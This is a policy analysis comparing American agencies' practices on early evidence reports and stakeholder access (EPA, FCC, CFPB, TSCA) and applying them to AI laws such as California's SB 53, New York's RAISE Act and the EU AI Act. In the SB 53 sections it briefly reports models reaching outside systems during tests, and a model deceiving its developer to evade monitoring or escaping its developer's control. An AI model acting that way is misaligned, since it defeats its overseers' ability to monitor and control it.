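The researchers think EPA and OSHA had opposite faults. EPA made its decisions with industry, out of public view. OSHA held trial-like hearings in which unions and companies could cross-examine each other's witnesses, and was so thorough that it finished very few rules.

They prefer the FCC's approach, in which the agency often begins with open questions and no draft. It settles some issues after the first round of comments, and then publishes a further notice with narrower questions about the rest. According to a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, only about one in nine of the FCC's opening notices between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a rule. Wagner, West and colleagues see several advantages in this:

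- Outsiders can respond before the staff have invested much in a particular answer.
- A group with two employees can cope with eight issues at a time, but not with 45.
- Commenters can reply to one another, so companies and campaigners do some of the checking that the agency would otherwise have to do itself.
- Once the agency has opened a docket, it requires outsiders to file a summary of any private meeting about the rule.

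Their best example is low-power FM, a class of small local radio stations. The FCC's proposal followed two petitions and 13,000 inquiries from people who wanted to run one. Over the following years the FCC issued six partial rules and four further notices, and it sided with the small stations against the established broadcasters more often than not. That was a success for people without much money. But each of them wanted a licence, and the people whom an AI safety rule protects have no comparable reason to follow a docket for years.

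The researchers quote critics of this approach at length. Law professor Philip Weiser argued that open-ended notices leave an agency's intentions unclear, so experienced lobbyists can work them out in private meetings. The summaries they file of those meetings are sometimes too vague to be much use to anyone else. Brad Bernthal, another law professor, argued that a process with no deadlines creates uncertainty that start-ups can't bear. A new AI company might have the same complaint if a regulator kept asking further questions while the company's larger rivals got used to the process.

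Only 9% of the FCC's recorded contacts came before the first notice, but the agency starts its log when it opens a docket, so earlier conversations may be missing. An agency can also ask open questions without disclosing its evidence, as the power-line case showed.

The main obstacle to copying the FCC may be who takes part. FCC rules often set one group of companies against another, such as big broadcasters against small ones, so companies expose weak claims when they reply to each other. The chemical manufacturers that EPA dealt with had no reason to correct one another. AI developers could behave either way. A company that lets anyone download its models would disagree with one that sells access to them about a duty to monitor how people use a model, but they would probably agree that regulators should define a reportable incident narrowly.

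### What a record of contacts would change

Agencies already have several ways of recording private contacts. Since 1983, an EPA policy known as the Fishbowl Memo has directed staff to put every written communication about a rule into the docket, along with any conversation that influences the decision. Without such policies, contacts before a proposal mostly go unrecorded. Wendy Wagner, the lead researcher on both EPA studies, has suggested either banning private contacts before a proposal or requiring agencies to log them.

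A log lets people see who is absent. Nobody could have calculated the 93% figure for the Volcker Rule without one. If the regulator publishes the log promptly, outsiders can also ask for a meeting or answer a claim while the question is still open. A log would also help judges, who review a rule on the written record and can't examine an argument that an official heard by phone.

How much anyone learns depends on what staff write down. In some of the Volcker entries, staff wrote only that the parties had discussed the rule. The Federal Reserve's entries were often more detailed. One recorded bankers' comments that some small banks were surprised to learn the rule might apply to them, which is specific enough for others to check.

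Yackee sets out the case against early disclosure. Officials need frank information to write a workable rule, and companies may say less if they expect their words to be published. She cites research on government budgeting suggesting that some secrecy is easier to defend early on if the later stages are open. The objection carries weight for AI, because publishing a developer's account of how its safeguards fail would help people get around them. That is a good reason to withhold some details, but not the names of the people at the meeting, its subject, or a list of the documents they left behind.

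Disclosure alone doesn't ensure balanced participation. EPA logged its contacts on the air pollution rules in enough detail for researchers to count them, but the imbalance persisted across 90 rules and 15 years. Because disclosure doesn't give groups the money to attend meetings, Wagner, West and colleagues suggest subsidies for groups with little money, citizen advisory boards, or proxies to speak for people who are absent.

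### Form letters and AI-written comments

Opening the process earlier also lets in mass campaigns. Among the Volcker letters, the Council recognised exact copies of the form letter but counted 766 lightly edited ones as individual opinions. In 2010, changing even a sentence took each sender some effort. A campaign can now have a language model write every letter differently, in the style of a nurse or a retired engineer, so software that looks for similar wording will find much less to match.

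ACUS recommended in June 2021 that agencies consider using software to group identical comments, and that they let people ask for the removal of comments falsely filed under their names. That advice came before chatbots were in wide use, and grouping works best when the copies resemble each other.

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted down rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had produced the comments with an AI-assisted platform. The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and some of those who replied said they had not submitted comments. The sample was too small to establish how many comments were false, or whether the board would have voted differently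 without them.

The danger is probably greatest for bodies like that one, whose members are mostly local politicians and may treat a pile of letters as a measure of public opinion. Stuart Shapiro's study of comments suggests that federal staff pay less attention to volume. Their problem is finding the few original arguments among thousands of plausible ones, which could take a small agency weeks.

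Campaigns have less reason to target an evidence report than a draft rule, because the report proposes nothing to oppose. The regulator can also ask for submissions that are hard to mass-produce, such as a test result with enough detail to repeat the test, or an error identified by page. It could check the identity of anyone who submits data and ignore how many letters only express a view.

The same technology could help the groups that were outnumbered in every study above. In 2010 a trade association needed its lawyers to write a 19,500-word submission. A campaign group with two staff can now use a language model to read a long technical report, compare it with published research and draft a detailed reply. But the group still has to know that the report exists, and a model can't find data that a company has not released.

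### Access to a frontier AI regulator

Publishing evidence early would address some causes of unequal access. It would alert people who have no regular contact at the agency and let outsiders see and dispute what the companies have told the regulator before staff base a draft on it.

Companies would turn their attention to the report, as tobacco companies did with the finding on second-hand smoke. The transport rules Yackee studied all began with a public notice that anyone could answer, yet about two in five of the people she asked still talked to officials privately. If a regulator's report on AI and biological weapons will influence a later rule, developers will want to discuss its wording with the staff who write it. Nobody has measured whether early publication reduces private lobbying or only makes it happen some months earlier. The available studies can't show this because none compares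 similar rules with and without an evidence report.

A regulator could log its contacts from the day it begins to collect evidence, because a log that started when the docket for the rule opened would miss the meetings that shaped the report. It could also send developers written questions, as EPA did with the factories, and publish the answers with the sensitive parts removed. A federal agency might be able to do this more quickly than usual, because there may be too few frontier developers for the request to need White House approval.

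The regulator could also hold a short second round in which commenters answer one another. That would matter most for claims based on private data. If a developer said that a proposed test gave too many false alarms, a rival that had run a similar test might disagree, and a university laboratory could try the test on a model it could download. Without this round, the regulator would have to trust the claim or check it alone.

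Access to data is the hardest thing to equalise. If a report consisted largely of developers' own summaries, everyone could comment on it but most would have little to check, much as the public could comment on EPA's chemical rules but had no toxicology to offer. Even with an open comment period, the regulator would still need the legal power to demand more data. With that power, it could give a few independent researchers confidential access to the underlying results, pay them for their time, and publish their assessment next to its own. Those researchers would then be in much the same position as the developers' staff when the report came out. No group outside industry was in that position in the chemical or air pollution cases.

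## Whether evidence can be kept apart from policy

The case for publishing evidence first assumes that a regulator can set out what it knows about a risk without deciding what to do about it. If it can't, its evidence report is in effect a draft rule. American agencies that regulate air pollution, consumer finance and chemicals have all tried to separate evidence from policy, with mixed results.

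### From separation to planning

By the early 1980s, federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation had become bitterly controversial. Some critics feared that agencies were bending the science to fit their policies, and Congress ordered a study of whether a separate body should do the scientific work. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) divided the job into risk assessment, which uses the available facts to define the harm an exposure does to people, and risk management, which weighs the possible responses, including their costs and politics, and chooses one.

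A full assessment covers whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large and uncertain the overall risk is. The committee accepted that policy still affects these steps. Laboratories give animals large doses, but people usually encounter small ones, so someone has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the harm from small doses. If several models fit the data, choosing the most cautious one is partly a policy judgement. The committee wanted agencies to make such choices in advance, in guidelines shared across the government. Agencies would then explain their assumptions in each written assessment, and independent scientists would review it.

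Tests of AI models leave a similar gap. A regulator might find that a model answers difficult virology questions, but need to know whether it would help a novice make a virus. The regulator could announce beforehand whether its reports will assume that a determined user can get around a developer's safeguards. If it decided this separately for each company's product, people would suspect it of picking the assumption that led to the conclusion it wanted.

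The committee rejected a separate body for assessing evidence. It compared arrangements at four agencies and found no clear advantage in any of them. A separate body would be slower to give regulators what they needed, and it would not fix the main problem, which was how little anyone knew about most of the hazards. The committee settled for a "clear conceptual distinction" between evidence and policy inside each agency.

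By 2009 the main complaint was that assessments took too long and didn't help anyone decide. Some had run for more than ten years, and EPA had been working on one, for the solvent trichloroethylene, since the 1980s. *Science and Decisions* (2009), written by a second National Research Council committee, kept the 1983 distinction but changed the starting point. Agencies had usually begun by asking how likely and how serious a possible harm was. The committee wanted them to begin by listing their options for dealing with the danger, including doing nothing, and then design an assessment to compare them.

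The committee gave two reasons for emphasizing early planning. Assessors who don't know what decision they are informing have no natural place to stop, so they can spend years refining estimates that nobody needs. They may also study the wrong thing. If people worry about a chemical in both their food and their water, an elaborate study of the water and a cursory look at the food will serve them badly. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) endorsed this emphasis.

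This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish findings with no policy attached. Suppose an AI regulator publishes a long study of whether models help people make biological weapons, then has to choose between testing models before release, restricting models that anyone can download, and making DNA suppliers screen their orders. If the researchers didn't know about these options, they may not have studied how much each would reduce the danger. But listing options early is a policy choice, because an option that nobody lists gets no analysis. The 2009 committee proposed letting officials and outsiders help pose the questions, while forbidding officials' preferences to influence the answers.

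### Air quality and the staff paper

EPA has the longest experience of trying to work this way. It sets national limits for six common air pollutants, including ozone, fine particles and lead. The Clean Air Act requires limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and EPA may not consider what they cost. Before setting a limit, it works through a chain of documents:

1. A science assessment summarises research on the pollutant's effects.
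2. A risk and exposure assessment estimates the harm under the current limit and under possible alternatives.
3. A policy assessment, long known as the staff paper, turns those findings into a range of possible limits.
4. The Administrator, a political appointee, proposes a limit, takes comments and issues the final rule.

A committee of seven outside scientists, which Congress required in 1977, reviews the documents with the help of larger expert panels. The Administrator can reject its advice but has to explain why.

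The EPA staff paper gives the Administrator options but leaves the decision to the Administrator. In 1997 it suggested a daily limit for fine particles of between 20 and 65 micrograms per cubic metre, and the Administrator chose 65. In 1990 it suggested a limit for lead of between 0.5 and 1.5, when the existing limit was 1.5, and the agency did nothing. EPA later said it had focused on other sources of lead that it judged more dangerous.

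In December 2006, Marcus Peacock, then EPA's deputy administrator, removed the staff paper from its reviews of air quality standards. His memo, *Process for Reviewing National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2006), replaced it with a policy assessment reflecting "the Agency's views", to be published as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. Peacock wanted to speed up the reviews, which the Clean Air Act requires every five years and which EPA consistently finished late.

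Critics were suspicious of the timing because the science advisers had just publicly protested that the Administrator's new limit for fine particles did not protect health. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, environmental groups and some scientists objected that the change shifted influence from staff and advisers to political appointees. The advisers doubted that it would save time and complained that the schedule did not let them review the risk assessment a second time before the notice appeared. Peacock gave way on that point in *Modifications to Process for Reviewing National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2007).

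| Document | Before December 2006 | December 2006 to May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Long "criteria document" | Shorter science assessment | Shorter science assessment |
| Risk | Usually a chapter of the staff paper | Separate report | Separate report |
| Options | Staff paper, which advisers reviewed in draft | Advance notice giving the agency's views | Policy assessment by staff, public before rulemaking |

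Lead was the first pollutant to go through the new procedure. A court order also required EPA to produce a staff paper for lead, so the review produced both a staff paper and an advance notice. Staff released their paper on 1 November 2007, and the advance notice, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2007), followed on 5 December.

In a letter of 22 January 2008, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (2008) called the staff paper excellent and the advance notice "completely unsuitable and inadequate" as a basis for a rule. The advisers conceded that parts of the notice were good, mainly those it drew from the staff paper, but they had several objections:

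- It listed many options without giving the scientific reasons for them.
- It asked whether lead should stay on the list of regulated pollutants at all, although the advisers had already told EPA that removing it was scientifically indefensible.
- It came near the end of the review, when an advance notice belongs at the beginning.
- It gave too much space to the method EPA had used to set the limit in 1978.

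The last objection is that a technical choice can greatly affect policy. In 1978 scientists had evidence of harm only in children with high levels of lead in their blood, so EPA tried to limit the number of children above a certain level. Under that method, reducing lead in a child already below that level counts as no benefit. By 2007 researchers had found harm at much lower levels, and EPA's risk assessment counted lost IQ points instead. An official who returned to the 1978 method could make a stricter limit look pointless without disputing any of the studies.

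The procedure reduced the advisers' own influence, so they weren't neutral about it, but they did have both documents. They said that without the staff paper they would not have had the data to advise the Administrator.

Their advice also contained policy. The Act asks them to recommend limits, and they recommended no more than 0.2 micrograms, but any such number depends partly on how much lost IQ is acceptable, which toxicology can't settle. When EPA asked current and former advisers how to separate science from policy more clearly, they disagreed. Officials can also use the principle of separation to keep scientists quiet. An EPA working group had wanted guidance to remind advisers of the distinction, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this, together with the other changes, raised the possibility that EPA meant to weaken the committee.

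EPA proposed a new lead limit in May 2008 and finalised it in October at 0.15 micrograms, a tenth of the old limit and stricter than the advisers' ceiling. But EPA averaged readings over three months, while the advisers had wanted one month. So a poor evidence document didn't lead to a weak standard, though we can't tell what would have happened if the court hadn't also required a staff paper. A good document doesn't guarantee that the regulator will follow its advisers. They approved the staff paper on ozone, but in March 2008 the Administrator chose a limit outside the range they had recommended.

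On 21 May 2009 a new Administrator, Lisa Jackson, restored the staff's document and dropped the advance notice (EPA 2009). She kept two of Peacock's changes, the shorter science documents and an early public workshop. Administrator Scott Pruitt also tested ways to streamline the process in a 2018 memo, according to the timeline in EPA's *Historical Information on the NAAQS Review Process*. The advisory committee is required by statute but the staff paper isn't, so any Administrator can abolish the paper with a memo. An AI law could prevent this by specifying who writes the evidence report and requiring its release before anyone proposes a rule.

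### The arbitration study

Congress can go further and forbid an agency to issue a rule until it has published its evidence. It did this for arbitration clauses, which appear in many credit card and bank account contracts. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually stop customers from joining a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to study the clauses and report to Congress before restricting them, and required any rule to be consistent with the study's findings.

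The Bureau asked the public in April 2012 how it should design the study, published preliminary results in December 2013 and sent Congress a 728-page report in March 2015. It found that fewer than 7% of people with an arbitration clause realised that it stopped them from suing in court. It counted 419 class settlements in federal courts over five years, covering about 160 million people and worth about $2.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. Consumers won a total of less than $400,000 in payments and debt relief in the arbitrations filed in 2010 and 2011 that the Bureau could follow to a decision.

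The Bureau proposed a rule in May 2016 and issued it in July 2017, after the presidency had changed hands. The rule would have let companies keep sending individual disputes to arbitration but barred them from using the clauses to block class actions. It would also have required them to send the Bureau records of their arbitrations, which the Bureau planned to publish. The House voted to repeal the rule the same month it was issued, and the Senate followed in October by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie. President Trump signed the repeal on 1 November, before companies had to comply.

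Opponents of the rule could accept the study, because its figures supported both sides. The few consumers who won money from an arbitrator got about $5,400 each on average, while class members who received cash got about $32. Opponents preferred that comparison, while supporters preferred the totals, since hardly anyone hires a lawyer or files for arbitration over a $30 fee. The choice depends on whether a large payment to a few people is better than a small payment to millions, and a longer study would not have resolved that. Critics also argued that the Bureau had given too little attention to the refunds companies give customers who simply complain.

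Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature, and stops the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same. The repeal covered the whole rule, so the duty to report arbitrations ended along with the ban. An AI regulator that combined a reporting duty with a limit on what developers may release would run the same risk, and could reduce it by issuing the two as separate rules. The Bureau's report survived because the Act applies only to rules, so the report's findings are still available to a future Congress. They would not be if the Bureau had published the evidence only as part of the rule.

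### A finding of unreasonable risk

Evidence has legal force under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The original 1976 law required EPA to weigh a chemical's danger against the cost of controlling it. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

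In June 2016, Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act to separate the question of whether a chemical is too risky from the question of how to regulate it. EPA now first decides whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk", without considering costs. It publishes a draft evaluation, takes comments, and has outside scientists review it. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule, and only then may it consider what the rule would cost.

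EPA chose the first ten chemicals in December 2016. It missed the legal deadline for most of them, but by early 2021 it had found that at least some uses of each one posed an unreasonable risk.

| Chemical | Typical use | Position at the change of president in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (chrysotile) | Chlorine production, gaskets, brakes | Ban, with phase-outs (March 2024) |
| Methylene chloride | Paint stripper, solvent | Ban on consumer and most industrial uses (May 2024) |
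| Trichloroethylene | Degreasing metal | Ban on all uses, some after long delays (December 2024) |
| Perchloroethylene | Dry cleaning | Ban on many uses; ten-year phase-out for dry cleaning (December 2024) |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Making other chemicals | Mostly workplace protections (December 2024) |
| N-Methylpyrrolidone | Solvent | Proposed rule (June 2024) |
| 1-Bromopropane | Degreasing, adhesives | Proposed rule (August 2024) |
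| Pigment Violet 29 | Paints, plastics | Proposed rule (January 2025) |
| HBCD | Flame retardant | No proposal |
| 1,4-Dioxane | Solvent and by-product | No proposal |

The obligation to act had some effect, since EPA finished rules for five of the ten chemicals after finishing very few restrictions on existing chemicals in the previous 40 years. But the other five had no final rule, and the finished rules were not secure. In June 2025 EPA told a court that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, then dropped that plan the next month. It also postponed some conditions on continued uses of trichloroethylene while companies challenged that rule.

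Much of the dispute over these chemicals was about what EPA should evaluate. During President Trump's first term, EPA left out many exposures through air, water and waste, arguing that other laws covered them. It often assumed that workers wore protective equipment, and it judged each use of a chemical separately. Its first evaluation of 1,4-dioxane, which contaminates drinking water, found unreasonable risks only to workers. When EPA added drinking water in 2024, it found unreasonable risks there too. EPA also left out asbestos already in older buildings until a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that it could not. It finished evaluating that asbestos in November 2024 and found an unreasonable risk.

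The Biden administration stopped assuming that workers would wear protective equipment and issued one risk finding for each chemical as a whole. In September 2025 EPA proposed to return to separate findings for each use and to give itself more freedom over which exposures to study. The chemicals had not changed, so most of these reversals came from decisions officials made before any toxicologist started work.

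An AI regulator would face similar choices. It could study only the models that companies release and ignore those they use internally, as EPA ignored the asbestos already in buildings. It could assume that safeguards work as the developer intends, which is like assuming that every worker wears a respirator. Either choice could leave a danger out of an accurate report. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the scope and asking for comments before the study begins, which would be easy because nobody would have written anything to defend yet.

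Early criticism sometimes changes a finding. In November 2018 EPA published a draft evaluation of Pigment Violet 29 that found no unreasonable risk, relying partly on company studies that outsiders could not fully read. In response to the published draft, environmental groups objected and EPA's outside reviewers said the data were too thin. The agency released more of the studies and used its power to order new tests, which filled the gaps in the data. In January 2021 it concluded that 10 of the pigment's 14 uses presented an unreasonable risk.

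### When officials rewrite the science

Reveal, an investigative news organisation, reported in February 2020 that EPA's scientists had based their draft evaluation of the solvent trichloroethylene on evidence that it damages the hearts of fetuses, and that the White House had directed the agency to change the draft. The version EPA published relied instead on damage to the immune system, which appears at higher doses. EPA still found an unreasonable risk in nearly every use, so the change mattered most for how strict a limit would be needed to protect people who kept using the solvent.

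Wagner (2021), in testimony to a House subcommittee, described political interference in science as a general weakness of American agencies. Agency scientists work under political appointees, who can revise a technical analysis before anyone outside sees it. The executive branch treats these revisions as internal deliberation and says the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them. Officials have also censored staff and chosen sympathetic members for the panels that review the science.

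Wagner proposes that, for major rules, staff review the research without political involvement, put their names on the report and release it before policymaking begins. Officials could still disagree, but they would have to do so in public. She considers EPA's air quality process the best existing model. The Clean Air Act helps by requiring EPA to put the drafts it sends to the White House in the public docket, along with the written comments it receives in response.

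Those documents exposed a late change to the 2008 lead rule. McClatchy, a newspaper group, reported that EPA had planned to require air monitors near factories emitting at least half a ton of lead a year. After the White House budget office objected, EPA raised the threshold to a full ton on the day of the court deadline. The exposure didn't stop the change, but opponents learned from it what to ask the next administration to undo. EPA went back to half a ton in 2010.

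Publishing early exposes interference only if officials haven't already edited the staff's version. If a minister's office approves the text before release, early publication just releases the altered version sooner. Early publication also doesn't reveal questions that officials told staff not to ask. Naming the scientists who wrote the report helps with both problems, because they have reputations to protect and can say in public what somebody removed. But naming staff also makes them easier to punish, so they would need legal protection.

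Wagner also warns that evidence can be biased before it reaches regulators. Research on drug trials has found that studies paid for by a manufacturer tend to favour its product. Agencies sometimes ask companies only for summaries of their studies, so outsiders can't check the work. Pesticide law prohibits EPA from openly sharing the safety studies it receives. People can read them only at its headquarters, and only after the agency has made its decision. Wagner wants companies to hand over full studies and disclose their contracts with researchers and how much control the researchers had.

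An AI regulator would face the same problem. If a developer designs a test, runs it on its own model and chooses which results to send, the regulator's staff can summarise those results honestly and still mislead readers. An evidence report should therefore show which findings come from the developer, which come from outside testers the developer paid, and which the regulator's staff reproduced.

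### Who could sign an AI evidence report

Civil servants at the regulator could write the report, as EPA's staff do. They would know which decisions were coming and could design the study around those decisions, as the 2009 committee wanted. But they would work for the officials most likely to want a particular answer.

A separate scientific body would be further removed from policy. The 1983 committee thought the loss of responsiveness outweighed this benefit, but its main argument was that a new body would know no more than the existing one. That is less true of AI, where a few testing institutes have skills and access to models that an ordinary regulator would struggle to match. A separate body still needs money and cooperation from the government, and in most countries a minister can change its priorities without passing a law.

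The third possibility is a panel of outside experts, like the one that writes the International AI Safety Report, whose authors control its content. Governments find it harder to rewrite such a report, but the panel is also furthest from the regulator's decision. It might report that a danger is growing but not whether a particular threshold would cover the right models.

A regulator could combine the first and third approaches. Its staff would sign the evidence report and tailor it to the choices ahead. Outside scientists would review the report and publish their opinion directly. In the lead review, the advisers could tell the Administrator that one document was sound and the other was not, and the public could read their letter. An AI regulator's reviewers would need the same freedom and access to developers' data.

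## How AI rules have been sequenced so far

California has come closest to publishing evidence before writing a rule for frontier AI, but only after its governor rejected a finished bill. The European Union passed its law first and left most of the technical detail for later. The US federal government proposed one AI rule, put another into force before taking comments, and has since turned to voluntary promises from companies.

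### California's veto and the report that followed

SB 1047, the safety-plan bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have set up a state board to oversee the largest models, defined by their cost and the computing they needed. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he refused a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where the technology's abilities are heading. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rejected that criticism in a statement on the California Senate website, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill.

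Newsom announced with the veto that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers would help produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the group's report, posted a draft online in March 2025 with a comment form. They received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups.

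The comments and a few months of new research changed the text. In the final version, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released on 17 June, the group argued more strongly against using computing power alone to decide which models a law covers. It also acknowledged that compulsory disclosure can raise free-speech problems in American courts, advised defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, and added recent evidence of danger drawn from developers' own documents. The group summarised the criticisms without naming the critics, and kept its own view on many points. An outsider therefore can't tell whether companies or campaigners got more of what they asked for, except where a commenter published its submission.

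The final report takes no position on any bill, but it sets out eight principles for policy, so it falls somewhere between an evidence report and an options report. Readers could challenge its findings and general direction, but they had no rule text to dispute.

### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the draft report came out. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, before it contained its main disclosure duties. Assembly amendments added those duties on 5 September 2025, after the final report, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

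*California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. When these developers release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, but the law sets no standard that the model has to meet.

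| What Bommasani and colleagues recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices and test results | Adopted, mostly for large developers |
| Outsiders check developers' claims | Mostly left out; developers only say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Independent researchers get legal protection when they probe models | Left out |
| Whistleblowers get protection even when nobody has broken a law | Adopted for employees who work on safety risks |
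| Incident reports are compulsory for developers and open to the public, with a narrow definition at first | Adopted |
| Computing power isn't the only test of who is covered | Partly adopted; revenue decides who has the heavier duties |
| The state can revise the thresholds and the measures behind them | Partly adopted; officials recommend changes and the Legislature decides |
| The public learns how people use models across the economy | Left out, apart from each model's intended uses |

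The clearest sign of influence is in SB 53's provision on revising definitions. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested judging a threshold by how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 tells state officials to consider almost exactly those points when they review the definitions, so the drafters probably took them from Bommasani and colleagues.

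The evidence made little difference, though, on the question that led to the veto. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. SB 53 does much the same, and the Legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day need their own law. California also reused the 10^26 figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI two years later, after a report had warned against relying on computing power. This could be anchoring, but there is also a more practical explanation. Companies prefer a single number across jurisdictions, and SB 53 directs officials to align with federal definitions where they can.

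Opponents also got a good deal after the report came out. The committee lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
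- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

People had about three weeks to comment on the draft report, but only six days to respond between the bill's last amendments and the committee hearing on the final version, which became law. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The trade groups that still opposed the bill or wanted more changes, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had little reason to spend effort on the report when they could bargain over the bill.

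### How California's law is meant to learn

An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In the final version, according to *California’s SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, drawing on recent evidence and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. This is a small, regular way of gathering evidence before changing the rules. Its weakness is that an out-of-date threshold stays in force until lawmakers pass another bill.

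The law also requires developers to give the state evidence. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. But these reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027.

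SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may leave out events regulators would want to know about. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. An unauthorised intrusion that hurts nobody mostly falls outside the definition, which generally requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The definition does include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to elicit this behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting narrowly because broad definitions had overwhelmed other reporting systems with trivial cases. They also recommended frequent reviews of what the reports were missing, but the yearly review SB 53 requires covers which developers and models fall under the law, not what counts as an incident.

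### The International AI Safety Report

Much of California's evidence came from Bengio's international panel. The panel's report is the clearest example in AI of an evidence report in the strict sense, because it describes what models can do and what might go wrong but recommends no policy. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for it. The report records where its 96 experts disagreed, for example on whether AI capabilities will advance slowly or extremely fast.

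The panel sorted the dangers by the strength of the evidence. It found clear evidence of harm from scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and breaches of privacy. For large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, it found evidence that was unclear but growing. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the risks directly on this classification. SB 53's findings then refer to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the panel's categories, and list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. So lawmakers aimed the statute at dangers for which the evidence was less settled. That makes sense for a disclosure law, which is meant to improve the evidence, but would have been harder to defend for a ban.

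SB 53 also excludes dangers from information people could find elsewhere in much the same form. This is the idea of marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to focus on.

The 20 academics who argued in 2025 for evidence-based AI policy also adopted the panel's standard for what counts as good evidence. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, although a shared author is weaker proof of influence than shared wording. None of the groups that used the panel's work could take policy straight from it. The Californians, for example, still had to work out a sensible threshold for themselves.

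The findings also aged quickly. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the panel's view that models couldn't independently carry out programming or research projects lasting several days, which was a fair summary in early 2025 but is already out of date. The panel published a second edition in February 2026, and a law that relied on the first would need a way to take the new one into account.

### New York follows California

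New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without commissioning a study like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and described it as building on California's framework. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. An early version also required yearly outside audits, but that requirement was dropped, as it had been in California.

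New York's Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to fill in the details. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to report anything under them. The office could publish its findings before it writes rules, and by then it should have some of California's experience to draw on. California's evidence seems to have helped New York indirectly, through a statute that New York could adapt.

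### Europe's law before its standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with much of its detail still missing. It sets general duties, on matters like data quality and human oversight, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were supposed to be able to meet these duties by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies that the European Commission had asked to write them ran late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties. The delay became law through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

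The standards bodies had enough evidence that biased recruitment software is harmful, but they hadn't agreed on how a company should test for bias and document the result. An evidence report might not have sped that up. The better lesson for an AI regulator is to avoid setting a start date for a duty before anyone knows how to comply with it, rather than to avoid legislating early.

For general-purpose models, the Commission instead invited about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners to comment on a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025, more than two months late but before the duties it explains took effect on 2 August. This is a nearly pure example of drafting early, because each draft was the basis for the next round of comments. Most leading developers signed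 the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The drafts are public, so someone could compare them provision by provision, as Leahey did with American rules, to see what the commenters changed.

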